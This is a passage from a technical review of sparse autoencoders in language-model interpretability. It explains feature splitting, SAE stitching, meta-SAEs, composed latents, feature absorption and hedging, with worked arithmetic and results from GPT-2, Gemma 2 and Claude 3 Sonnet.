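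The digit latent raised the probability of much the same next tokens as the letter latent, but it raised the probability of digits far less. This is because the tokeniser merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a digit token rarely has another digit after it. The split between the two latents thus matched a regularity that the language model had learned.

The researchers linked latents in different SAEs if their activations were similar enough, and followed three latents for technical writing from the smallest SAE to the larger ones. Some latents split, but others merged with parts of their neighbours to form a more specific latent, so splitting did not always produce a tree. In general, the larger SAEs had more specific latents.

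Templeton and colleagues found the same effect in Claude 3 Sonnet, with SAEs of 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents. The smallest had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. The two larger SAEs also had a novel group of latents for earthquakes, with no counterpart nearby in the smallest.

How often a concept appears in the training text helps predict which novel latents to expect. Chemical elements that the text mentioned often almost always had their own latent, while rare elements mostly didn't. Templeton and colleagues found a similar pattern for cities, animals and foods. A concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest SAE, with about 12 million live latents, that is a little less than one mention in 12 million tokens.

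Even in this SAE, Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 per cent of London's boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list them all. The same SAE had eleven latents for San Francisco. A larger dictionary can therefore split common concepts further while still having no latents for some rarer ones.

### Stitching two SAEs together

These examples show that splitting and discovery both occur, but not how much each contributes. Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching to separate them. Because each latent adds its own term to the reconstruction, a latent from one SAE can also add a term to another SAE's reconstruction of the same layer.

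They used the eight GPT-2 small SAEs described earlier, with 768 to 98,304 latents. They also used two SAEs from Gemma Scope, an open collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The procedure for a smaller and a larger SAE has four steps:

1. For each latent in the larger SAE, find the latent in the smaller SAE with the most similar direction. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.
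2. Call the latent novel if this similarity is below a threshold, and a reconstruction latent otherwise. The threshold is 0.7 for the GPT-2 SAEs and 0.4 for Gemma Scope.
3. Add the novel latents to the smaller SAE, one at a time.
4. Link each reconstruction latent to every latent in the smaller SAE that it resembles above the threshold. The links form groups. In each group, replace the smaller SAE's latents with the larger SAE's.

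Step 3 lowers the error but raises L0, because the hybrid has extra latents. Step 4 lowers L0 on average, because the larger SAE represents similar information with fewer active latents. Leask and colleagues repeated the steps to move gradually from 768 latents to 12,288. The method also worked between the two Gemma Scope SAEs.

For the first pair, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE were novel. Adding all of them to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10 per cent. Added individually, 628 of the 657 lowered the error. Of the 879 reconstruction latents, 598 raised the error when added without removing any latents from the smaller SAE, because the hybrid then represented the same information twice.

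One novel latent was active on the phrase "make sure", and the closest directions in the smaller SAE had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE was missing something specific about the phrase, since its error was 0.59 higher when this latent was active than when it was inactive, while the larger SAE's error was 0.29 higher.

Leask and colleagues report that swapping lowers the error on average, but that an individual swap generally raises it. After the last swap the hybrid is almost the same as the larger SAE, so the error must end near 2.22, down from 2.72. The novel latents account for slightly more than half of that drop, and the swaps together must account for most of the rest. A single swap may raise the error because the new latents reconstruct well only alongside others from the same SAE.

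Random variation in training can't explain most of the novel latents. When Leask and colleagues compared two SAEs of the same size, 94 per cent of latents had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.7, but only 57 per cent did in the first pair of different sizes.

The threshold is still a rough guide to which latents are new because, as Shi and colleagues point out, it cuts a continuous range of similarities in two. A latent with a similarity of 0.6 to an existing one counts as novel even though the two are closely alike. For comparison, random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04. Composed latents can also fall on either side of the threshold. An equal blend of two perpendicular directions has a similarity of 0.71 to each, just enough to count as a reconstruction latent, but an equal blend of three has only 0.58 and counts as novel. Adding a blend of three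 to an SAE that already has its parts should usually raise the error. Only 29 novel latents did so in the first pair, so such blends were probably uncommon there, although they may be more common in larger SAEs.

### The arithmetic of composed latents

In some groups in the stitching graph, one latent from the larger SAE was linked to several latents in the smaller one. Leask and colleagues took this as a sign of composition, which they illustrated with coloured shapes. Simple splitting would produce the opposite pattern, with several latents in the larger SAE linked to one in the smaller.

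Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, and every object has one of each. Each of the six features has its own direction, of length 1 and perpendicular to the others. The activation for a blue square is the sum of the "blue" and "square" directions, like the point (1, 1) in the earlier example.

An SAE with six latents, one per feature, needs two active latents to reconstruct the blue square. An SAE with nine latents can have one for every combination. Its "blue square" latent points halfway between "blue" and "square" and, like the diagonal vector, lowers L0 from 2 to 1 and L1 from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Both SAEs reconstruct the inputs perfectly, so the nine-latent SAE has a lower loss under an L1 penalty. Colour and shape are independent in this example, so composition doesn't require them to be correlated.

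The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of attributes. If each attribute has three possible values, the two kinds of dictionary compare as follows:

| Attributes | Latents, one per value | L1 | Latents, one per combination | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 27 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 15 | 5 | 243 | 2.24 |
| 10 | 30 | 10 | 59,049 | 3.16 |

A larger SAE can therefore keep lowering its L1 by replacing general latents with combinations, without representing any new feature.

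*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) describes a similar extreme for a real language task. A sentence introduces two people, such as Anna and Tom, then says that Tom gave something to someone, and the model has to predict "Anna". The prompts vary in three attributes: the repeated name, the other name and the order in which the two first appear. With 216 possible names, an SAE needs fewer than 500 latents to have one for each value of each attribute, but about 93,000 to have one for each combination.

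Makelov and colleagues regard the second dictionary as the worst case for interpretation. Each latent is active on exactly one kind of prompt, but no latent stands for "the other name is Anna". A researcher would have to replace the entire code to change only that name in the model's activations.

### Meta-SAEs

If large SAEs contain many composed latents, it should be possible to decompose them. Leask and colleagues tried this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the directions of another SAE's latents instead of a network's activations. The meta-SAE's latents are called meta-latents.

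"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" describes a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents, trained on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. On average, four meta-latents were active for each direction, and each meta-latent was active for about 85 directions. The meta-SAE explained 55.47 per cent of the variance in the directions.

The latent for Albert Einstein activated meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby activated meta-latents for sports, Ireland and words starting with R. A latent for the Android operating system activated meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

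To test whether such decompositions make sense in general, Leask and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, to describe each latent from the texts that activated it and each meta-latent from the latents it was active for. They then gave the model the descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and asked it which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73 per cent of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

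The other four options were random latents, which makes the test fairly easy. A description that mentions science is enough to pick the Einstein latent over one for commas. The test didn't require choosing between Einstein and another German physicist, which would show whether the meta-latents capture what is specific to a latent.

Leask and colleagues also found that many meta-latents closely resembled latents in the SAE with 3,072 latents. When they replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction became only slightly worse. Latents from a small SAE can therefore be combined to approximate those of a larger one.

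The word "approximate" matters here, because the meta-SAE left about 45 per cent of the variance unexplained. There are at least three possible reasons:

- The latents may contain specific information that their shared parts lack. Many people are famous German scientists, and the network needs something more to tell Einstein from the others.
- The meta-SAE may have been too small, or four active meta-latents too few.
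- Some of the variation may be noise from training the original SAE.

If the remainder is mostly noise, the Einstein latent is little more than a composite, but if it is mostly specific information, the latent represents something that no combination of the general latents can replace. Shi and colleagues also note that the experiment analyses only the directions of latents, not the network's activations or the effects of changing them. It therefore can't establish that GPT-2 itself builds its representation of Einstein from these parts.

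### Two readings of splitting

One interpretation of feature splitting is that the narrowest latents are the network's true features, and a small SAE merges them because it has too few latents to represent each one separately. This follows from Anthropic's conjecture that a large enough SAE might find the true features. Anthropic's researchers suggested that the merged features have similar directions because they have similar effects. For example, a network might have several features for full stops in different contexts, all of which make a space and a capital letter more likely to follow.

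Demian Till argued for the opposite reading in 2024, that the general features are the true ones and the narrow latents are composites that result from the sparsity penalty. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, summarises Till as arguing that an SAE with enough latents should encode combinations of features rather than the features themselves.

We can use the objective to quantify this argument. Suppose an SAE has room for one more latent, which could represent either a missing feature or a composite of two features that the SAE already represents. Assume that all features have perpendicular directions and a strength of 1. A latent for the missing feature lowers the loss by $(1-\lambda/2)^2$ each time that feature occurs, while the composite lowers it by $(2-\sqrt{2})\lambda - \lambda^2/4$ each time its two features occur together.

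If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the two amounts are 0.90 and 0.056, so the composite is the better addition only if the combination is more than 16 times as common as the missing feature. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the combination needs to be only about 2.4 times as common. A stronger sparsity penalty therefore produces composites sooner. Under either penalty, a growing SAE can add composites of common features before it has found all the rare ones. This would fit the eleven latents for San Francisco and the missing London boroughs.

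Anders, Neo and colleagues reported in 2024 that SAEs also find composed features in small toy models, where the experimenters know the true features. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes the typical result as a latent for "red triangle" instead of separate latents for "red" and "triangle". An SAE can therefore learn composites when the true features are simpler, but these experiments can't establish how many of a language model's narrow latents arise this way.

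The geometry of the latents is consistent with both readings, so it can't be used to choose between them. Split latents usually have similar directions, as Anthropic's reading predicts, but so do composites that share a feature. In the example of coloured shapes, the directions of "blue square" and "blue circle" have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

A latent's effects on predictions are better evidence of whether it is a feature in its own right, but they aren't conclusive either. In *Towards monosemanticity*, a latent for the word "the" in mathematical writing made words such as "denominator" and "remainder" more likely. A narrower latent for "the" in writing about machine learning made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely. The narrower latent could be a feature in its own right, or it could be the sum of a general latent for "the" and one for machine learning, since a composite direction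 combines the effects of its parts.

A stronger test would be to change the activations of the narrow latents and check whether each has a distinct role in the network's computation. Makelov and colleagues had found a case that calls for this test. In GPT-2 small, the order of the two names in a prompt has only two possible values, but it was spread over at least ten latents, each active on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme. Shi and colleagues found no study that established distinct roles for these latents.

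### Splitting in data with two clusters

Makelov and colleagues report in an appendix that an SAE with 1,000 latents has a lower loss than the best SAE with two latents on data that contain only two clusters. Shi and colleagues discuss this result.

The data points have 100 dimensions. Half are scattered around a centre $\mu$ of length 2 and half around $-\mu$, with Gaussian noise of variance 1 in every dimension. The obvious description has two latents, one for each cluster. When Makelov and colleagues trained an SAE with only two latents, it learned this solution for $\lambda$ between about 1 and 3.

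They then asked whether a larger SAE would keep the two-latent solution given enough data. Because no finite training run could test this, they built the larger SAE by hand. They drew 1,000 random points from the same two clusters, used them as the latent directions, and gave every latent the same threshold. For each value of $\lambda$, they adjusted the encoder's scale and compared the loss with the lowest loss they could find using two latents.

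The random SAE had the lower loss at every value of $\lambda$ up to about 7. Above that, the best two-latent SAE was active on less than 2 per cent of the data, so the comparison was no longer very informative. More data would not reverse the result, because the directions didn't depend on a training set. When Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs with many latents, those SAEs also used many of them.

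This is possible because of the noise. The average squared length of a data point is 104, with 4 from the centre and 100 from the noise. Two latents along $\mu$ and $-\mu$ can account for at most 5 of that, including the noise along the same line. At least 99 remains, and a latent that points towards a random data point can capture some of it for nearby points. Splitting therefore doesn't prove that the data have a finer structure. But the example is extreme, because about 95 per cent of the variation is noise, and real activations may contain much less.

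Dorrell extends the argument to dictionaries with an unlimited number of latents. If an SAE reconstructs a data point using two latents with different directions, one new latent that points in the direction of the reconstruction can produce the same result with a lower L1, as the "blue square" latent did. A dictionary with one latent for every data point can therefore achieve the lowest possible loss.

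Splitting can stop earlier if many points lie in the same direction, since they can share a latent. Dorrell gives an exact condition. With a penalty of $\lambda$ times L1, another latent can lower the loss only if the reconstruction of some point is off by more than $\lambda/2$. In the example of coloured shapes with six latents, the penalty shrinks each of the two active coefficients by $\lambda/2$, so the reconstruction is off by $\lambda/\sqrt{2}$ and another latent can lower the loss. With nine latents, the reconstruction is off by exactly $\lambda/2$, so splitting stops.

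Splitting stops at nine only because colour and shape always have the same strength. If "blue" could be weak or strong while "square" stayed the same, blue squares would point in a continuous range of directions, and splitting could continue along that range. The same happens when the concept itself is continuous.

Dorrell's result describes an ideal code without the limits of an SAE's encoder, and real SAEs have far fewer than one latent per data point. Anthropic's largest SAE in 2023 had 131,072 latents for 8 billion activations, or one for every 61,000. The result shows that an L1 penalty alone does not make splitting stop at a set of general features.

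### Broad latents that persist or return

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, found that most latents from a small SAE survive in much larger ones, which is evidence against the idea that splitting steadily replaces general latents with specific ones. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73 per cent of the latents for one model and 69 per cent for the other had a counterpart in every larger SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

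The larger SAEs had about as many broad latents as the smaller ones, and the number of narrow latents grew with SAE size. In the largest SAE for one model, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs in which a narrow latent belonged under a broader one, such as "jazz" under "music".

Some splits also separated largely unrelated meanings. One latent in a smaller SAE was active on mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, while the largest SAE had separate latents for these. In this case the narrow latents look like better candidates for features than the broad one, as Anthropic's reading would predict.

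Other broad latents disappeared and then came back. The SAE with 512 latents had one for the initial letter "a", which was active on 96 per cent of the examples starting with "ab". In the SAE with 2,048 latents, the closest match was active on only 24 per cent of them, and a new latent covered most of the rest. Peng and colleagues expressed the new latent's direction in terms of latents from the largest SAE and found that it was a composite, mainly "ab" with some "a". In the largest SAEs, a general latent for "a" was again active on most of the examples.

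Peng and colleagues used TopK SAEs and allowed 32 active latents in the smaller ones but 128 in the largest two. When they allowed 128 in all of them, the general latent no longer disappeared. They concluded that splitting may result mainly from too tight a limit on active latents.

The coloured shapes show why such a limit matters. If a TopK SAE can use only one latent per object, it needs a latent for each of the nine combinations. If it can use two, six latents are enough, one for each colour and each shape, and activating the second adds no penalty. With an L1 penalty, every active latent adds to the loss, so composites still give a lower loss however many latents the SAE may use. This may partly explain why Peng and colleagues found more stable latents than Dorrell's theory would suggest.

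Peng and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for stability. They assume that activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of features and that no two features always occur together. If the limit on active latents matches the data, an SAE should recover the most common features first and keep them as it grows. Recovery of a rare feature is guaranteed only once the SAE is large enough that the features it leaves out are, in total, rarer than that feature.

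Their measurements support this account for common latents but are weaker evidence for the rest. The latents that persist from the SAE of size 4,096 make up only about 2 per cent of the largest SAE, and many of the others could still be composites. The results also come from embeddings of whole texts, whereas Leask and colleagues used SAEs with an L1 penalty on activations at individual tokens. Repeating the stitching and meta-SAE experiments on GPT-2 with a looser limit on active latents would show whether the composed latents there disappear too.

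## Feature absorption in hierarchies of concepts

When a broad latent splits, narrower latents replace it. In feature absorption, the broad latent stays in the dictionary and still seems to represent the whole concept, but it is inactive on some examples of that concept, and a narrower latent is active on them instead.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard example. One SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B has a latent that is active on most tokens starting with S, but not on "short". The SAE also has a latent for the word "short", whose direction includes a component for the letter S. The reconstruction of "short" therefore still encodes that the word starts with S, without any contribution from the S latent.

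"Starts with S" and "short" form a hierarchy. "Starts with S" is the parent feature and "short" is the child, because "starts with S" occurs whenever "short" does and often occurs without it.

### Why absorption lowers the loss

Let the parent have direction $p$ and the child direction $q$, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. An input that contains only the parent is $p$, and an input that contains both is $p + q$. Two dictionaries with two latents each can reconstruct these inputs exactly:

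| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the parent latent | $p$ | $p$ |
| Direction of the child latent | $q$ | $(p+q)/\sqrt{2}$ |
| Activations on $p$ (parent, child) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Activations on $p+q$ (parent, child) | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
| L0 on $p+q$ | 2 | 1 |
| L1 on $p+q$ | 2 | 1.41 |

The saving is the same as for the "blue square" latent, but that latent had to be added to the ones for "blue" and "square", because each of those features also occurs without the other. In a hierarchy, the child never occurs without its parent, so the SAE doesn't need a latent that points along $q$. Absorption therefore takes no extra latents and can happen as soon as the child has a latent of its own.

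An SAE's encoder can produce these activations exactly. If the parent latent's encoder row is $p - q$, its activation is 1 on the input $p$ and 0 on $p + q$. The child latent's row can be $\sqrt{2}\,q$, which gives activations of 0 and 1.41 on the same inputs. Absorption therefore changes which inputs activate the parent latent and changes the child latent's decoder direction. The parent's decoder direction and the set of inputs that activate the child stay the same.

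Only some exceptions are possible, because a ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that one latent can pick out a set of inputs exactly only if the smallest convex region containing the set does not intersect the smallest convex region containing all other inputs. "Short" can be an exception if it lies far out in a direction of its own, as $p + q$ does. A single boundary could not exclude a child that lay in the middle of its parent's other cases.

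Absorption can also be partial. Suppose the child latent carries a share $\delta$ of the parent's strength and the parent latent supplies the rest. The L1 of the input $p + q$ is then

$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

The penalty falls steadily from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.62 at $\delta = 0.5$ and 1.41 at $\delta = 1$, so every small step towards absorption lowers it. Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result, but their penalty falls from 2 to 1 because they let the child's vector grow longer than 1.

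They also tested the idea on artificial activations built from four perpendicular features, using an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, each latent matched one feature. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE learned the absorbing pair in the table, and the other two latents still matched one feature each.

Absorption was partial when the data were less regular. In one test, the parent's strength varied. When both features had strength 1, the child latent had an activation of 1.27 and the parent latent 0.22, so $\delta$ was about 0.78. In another test, 5 per cent of the child's occurrences came without the parent. The parent latent's activation on joint occurrences fell only to 0.67, so $\delta$ was about a third. Such exceptions limit absorption because a fully absorbing pair can't accurately reconstruct the child when it occurs without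 the parent. Its best reconstruction of that input, $q$, has a squared error of 0.5.

Chanin and colleagues also found absorption without an L1 penalty, in autoencoders trained with BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs. Here absorption helps indirectly, by freeing one active latent to reduce the error elsewhere. When the limit on active latents is high, the freed latent reduces the error only slightly.

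### Counting the missing words

First letters make a good test because every word has a known correct answer. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that list a few words with their first letters and end with a word whose letter is missing. They recorded the activations at that last word and, for each letter, trained a linear probe, which is a classifier that uses a single direction in the activations. They then compared the probes with the latents of the Gemma Scope SAEs, which have about 16,000 or 65,000 each.

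In every SAE, the letter latents classified words less well than the probes did. At low L0, the latents were rarely active on wrong words but missed many right ones. At high L0, the reverse was true.

The "short" example comes from layer 3 of the model. The direction of the "short" latent has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the S latent's. But the "short" latent is about five times as active on that word as the S latent normally is, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

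To test whether the model uses this component, Chanin and colleagues set one latent at a time to zero and measured the model's score for the correct letter minus the average score for the other letters. Zeroing the "short" latent reduced this difference by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. When they removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. The model's answer therefore depended on the S component of that latent rather than on something else about the word.

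The low similarity of 0.12 also shows why absorption can lower the L1 penalty. If we treat the probe's direction as the letter feature and the rest of the latent as the word, the word part is about 8.3 times as strong as the letter part. In units of the letter's strength, the L1 norm would be about 9.3 with separate latents and about 8.3 with absorption. The letter adds almost nothing to the penalty when it is absorbed, because adding a short vector to a long one perpendicular to it barely changes the length.

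Chanin and colleagues turned the example into a general measure, the absorption rate, with four steps for each letter:

1. Find the latents that together classify the letter. There can be more than one, since some letters split into separate latents for capitals and lower case.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of these latents are inactive.
3. On each of these words, estimate the effect of removing every active latent. Count the word as a case of absorption if the most important latent has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.
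4. Divide the number of cases by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly.

The rate is probably an underestimate because it leaves out words where the letter latent is only weakly active and words where several latents together represent the letter. The measure also stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it outputs its answer, so removing latents at the word itself has little effect. Shi and colleagues note that a recent audit of common SAE metrics did not cover the absorption score, so its reliability is less well established than that of some others.

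### Effects of dictionary size and sparsity

Absorption occurred in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds of public ones and some that they trained on two other language models. The rate was higher in SAEs with more latents and in SAEs with a lower L0. Jin, Wang and colleagues (*C²R*, 2026) measured an average absorption rate of 0.19 in BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

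A small SAE has no latent for "short", so the S latent has to be active on that word. A larger SAE has latents for rarer words, and each of these can also encode its word's first letter, so the S latent no longer has to be active on such words. The S latent may therefore become less reliable as the dictionary grows, even while the total error falls.

Consistent with this effect of L0, Peng and colleagues found that allowing more active latents kept their general latent for "a" from disappearing. Absorption in a large TopK dictionary may therefore result partly from comparing dictionary sizes at too low an L0. An L1 penalty, however, favours absorption at any L0, just as it favours composites.

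These gaps matter when researchers try to control a model through its latents. Chanin and colleagues tried to make Gemma 2 2B name a wrong first letter by switching off the latent for the right letter and switching on another. This worked better with the smaller SAEs. Results for individual words varied widely around the average, with some edits succeeding completely and others doing nothing. Absorption would produce this pattern, because switching off a letter's latent has no effect on a word for which it was already inactive.

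### Hedging in dictionaries that are too small

Larger dictionaries may have more absorption, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that small ones have a different fault, which they call hedging. When an SAE has too few latents to give two correlated features one each, the latent for one feature also picks up part of the other.

Suppose the same parent and child have only one latent between them, and the child is present in a fifth of the parent's occurrences. If the latent points along $p$, it misses the child entirely, and the mean squared error is 0.20 per occurrence of the parent. Adding 0.24 units of $q$ for every unit of $p$ introduces a small error when the parent occurs alone, but lowers the mean squared error to 0.153, the lowest that any single direction can achieve.

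Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with one latent on data of this kind, and the child's share of the latent was indeed about a quarter of the parent's. A stronger L1 penalty didn't remove the mixture, because the mixed latent is active on exactly the same inputs as a pure one would be. When the features were correlated but not strictly hierarchical, a strong enough penalty did restore the pure latent. Features that tended not to occur together also mixed, but with a negative sign.

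Absorption occurs because it lowers the sparsity penalty, and it gets worse as the dictionary grows. Hedging occurs because it lowers the squared error, and it gets worse as the dictionary shrinks. Hedging adds some of the child feature to both the parent latent's direction and its encoder row, while absorption subtracts the child from the encoder row only.

Chanin and colleagues used this difference to measure hedging in language models. They trained an SAE, then continued training two copies, one with 64 added latents and one without. If the old latents had contained parts of the features that the new latents now represent, their directions should shift along those of the new latents. The measure is the size of this shift minus the shift along 64 random directions.

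In SAEs with between 128 and 65,536 latents, hedging was by far the strongest at 4,096 latents and below. It fell as the SAEs grew, but had not reached zero even at 65,536. When a single latent was added to an SAE with 8,192 latents, the new latent learned to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most was for "rel", an HTML attribute mainly used to link style sheets.

The shift probably includes some ordinary feature splitting. A broad punctuation latent would also change direction if a new latent began to represent commas in its place. Whether the old latent was a mixture or a good latent for a broad concept is partly a matter of definition. The artificial data avoid this problem because the true features are known.

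So absorption begins at dictionary sizes where hedging still occurs, and SAEs with about 65,000 latents show both. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of several sizes together, reduce absorption but bring back some of the hedging seen in small dictionaries.

### Why a parent and child can't both keep clean latents

Absorption gives a lower loss than separate latents for a parent and a child. Dorrell proves that, under an L1 penalty, the separate latents are not even a local optimum, so some small change to them always lowers the loss.

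The proof rests on a condition that every pair of latents must meet at an optimum. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the directions of two latents, A and B, and let $m$ be the average activation of B over all inputs. For an input on which B has activation $z$, define

$$r = \frac{z}{m} - 1$$

The value of $r$ is −1 when B is inactive and positive when B is more active than average. The condition is that $-\cos\theta$ lies between the lowest and highest values of $r$ on the inputs where A is inactive.

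Two independent latents usually pass. For example, if B is active on a tenth of inputs, always at the same strength, then $r$ is 9 when B is active and −1 when it is not. Because A and B are independent, both values occur among the inputs without A, and the range between them includes every possible value of $-\cos\theta$.

A parent latent and its child fail the condition unless they have the same direction. Let A be a latent for dogs and B a latent for labradors. Whenever the dog latent is inactive, so is the labrador latent, and $r$ is always −1. The condition then requires $\cos\theta = 1$. If the two directions differ, moving a little of the dog direction into the labrador latent lowers the loss. This is the first small step in $\delta$ described above.

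Feature splitting and absorption both turn a hierarchy of concepts into categories that exclude each other. In splitting, the dictionary has a latent for each dog breed and none for dogs in general. In absorption, it keeps a general dog latent but restricts it to dogs whose breed has no latent. Dorrell describes absorption as splitting with one leftover category. On this account, a growing dictionary could move gradually from absorption to splitting. Each new breed latent would remove some cases from the dog latent, which would have none left once every breed had its own latent.

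The same theory predicts hedging. If the dictionary has a latent for dogs but none for labradors, an optimal dog latent must include some of the labrador direction, even if the two directions are perpendicular.

Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. He checked about 14 million pairs, formed from 3,700 latents that were active often enough to test, and found no violations on English Wikipedia or the kind of web text used in training. But violations appeared when he ran the same SAE on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, and when he applied it to other layers of the model.

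Most of these violations were hierarchies absent from the training text. For example, one latent responds to French loan words in English. On French Wikipedia, it was active very widely, including whenever a latent for "as" and "like" was active, so it became that latent's parent. The violations also show that not every dictionary would meet the condition.

Still, the clean result on web text is weaker evidence than 14 million pairs might suggest, because the condition depends on the range of $r$ and not on how often each value occurs. A single input on which the labrador latent is strongly active without the dog latent can widen the range enough for the pair to pass. A near-perfect hierarchy with a few stray activations would therefore not count as a violation. Dorrell notes that the conditions are necessary for an optimum but not sufficient, and that they again describe an ideal code. He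 also notes that he tested only pairs and some larger sets.

### Less absorption at the same size

The penalties considered so far are computed separately for each input. Jin and colleagues argue that this is the underlying cause of the problem, and add a penalty computed from activations across a batch of inputs. For a latent and the latent closest to it in direction, the new term computes the L2 norm of each one's activations over the batch and adds the two norms.

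Suppose that 100 inputs in a batch contain the parent and 20 of these also contain the child. The two solutions then compare as follows:

| | Separate latents | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Total L1 | 100 + 20 = 120 | 80 + 28.3 = 108.3 |
| Penalty across the batch | √100 + √20 = 14.5 | √80 + √40 = 15.3 |

The L1 penalty favours absorption, and the batch penalty favours separate latents. But the batch penalty is even lower for partial absorption, with a minimum of 14.1 at $\delta = 1/3$ in this example. The penalty discourages absorption only above a certain $\delta$, so the theoretical guarantee is conditional. Jin and colleagues report that 88.1 per cent of the 4,555 absorbing pairs they examined met the condition.

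The full method also multiplies the penalty for each pair of latents by the square of their cosine similarity. Perpendicular latents then incur no penalty, which removes the advantage of partial absorption in the example. The weighting also keeps the method from merging unrelated latents. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the method may still suppress some genuine features whose directions are similar.

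In BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents, the added penalty reduced the absorption rate from 0.191 to 0.066, averaged over five training runs, with no loss of accuracy. Matryoshka SAEs reached 0.036 but reconstructed the activations slightly less well. Part of the reduction could be an artefact if the penalty spreads a letter over several latents, because the absorption rate doesn't count such cases. Even so, the number of latents and the L0 were the same with and without the penalty, so the amount of absorption at a given size depends heavily on the training objective. A high rate doesn't by itself show that a dictionary is too large.

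### A second meaning of absorption

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" differently, to mean that the dictionary represents a whole family of concepts, such as apples, bananas and pears, by one shared direction for fruit. The child concepts then have no latents of their own. In the first-letter case they do, and the parent latent fails to activate on some of the inputs it should represent.

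Zhang and colleagues calculate when the shared direction is cheaper. Each child is the sum of a parent direction of length 1 and a perpendicular part of its own with length $\alpha$. If $k$ children are present at once, a code with one latent per child has no error and costs $\lambda k$ under an L0 penalty. A single parent latent costs only $\lambda$ but leaves a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent latent alone is therefore cheaper when

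$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5 for two children and 0.33 for four. A stronger penalty or more similar children favour the shared direction.

This calculation worked well on artificial data, but the evidence from a language model is less direct. Zhang and colleagues tested it on Pythia-160m, using word families from WordNet, a database of word meanings. Their preregistered test gave a correlation of +0.41, whereas the theory predicted a negative one. They traced this to differences in family size and developed another measure, which compares how well the SAE's directions match the parent and the children. On held-out families, this measure's correlations with the predicted threshold were −0.61 and −0.91 at two layers.

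They also argue that hedging can't explain the result, because the encoder rows and directions of the latents were closely aligned, with a median cosine similarity of 0.94. But *Feature Hedging* found that hedging changes both in the same way, so close alignment doesn't rule it out. A shared fruit direction is closer to hedging, or to a broad latent that has not yet split, than to the S latent not activating on "short".

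### Do image dictionaries show absorption?

Similarly, the blobs in Olshausen and colleagues' image dictionaries stay inactive where a ridge fits better. Suppose a blob and a ridge have a cosine similarity of 0.6 and a patch exactly matches the ridge. The blob's inner product with the patch is then 0.6, which would make the blob look like a good match on its own. But when the dictionary also contains the ridge, the ridge accounts for the whole patch, so the blob stays inactive.

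As with "short", the sparsity penalty causes a more specific element to be active in place of a more general one. The S latent's inactivity on "short" is an error because the word does start with S. Nobody has labelled the patch as containing a blob, so the blob element's inactivity isn't an error in the same sense, and Olshausen and colleagues regard it as useful. The behaviour counts as a fault in language models but a strength in image coding, largely because language researchers have a parent concept to check against.

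The blob and ridge also need not form a hierarchy. The ridge overlaps with the blob because of their shapes, whereas strict absorption requires a child atom's direction to take on a component of a separate parent feature. Nothing in the image objective prevents this, and the arithmetic is the same for photographs. Because image atoms can have negative coefficients, a child that occurs without its parent can still be rebuilt exactly by using the absorbing atom and subtracting the parent. Absorption can therefore tolerate more exceptions to the hierarchy in images.

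If the parent atom stays fixed and the code is exact, we can work out when this pays. Let $s$ be the share of the child's occurrences that include the parent. The average L1 over the child's occurrences is

$$\sqrt{1+\delta^2} + s + \delta(1-2s)$$

Some absorption lowers this cost whenever $s$ is above one half, and full absorption is best when $s$ is above about 0.85. An image dictionary could therefore absorb features that are only loosely hierarchical, such as a texture that usually appears on one kind of surface.

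Olshausen and Field's artificial images, built from known parts, suggest a way to check for feature absorption. If one part appeared only where another was also present, their method should learn an atom that combines the two. The known parts would serve as the labels that photographs lack.

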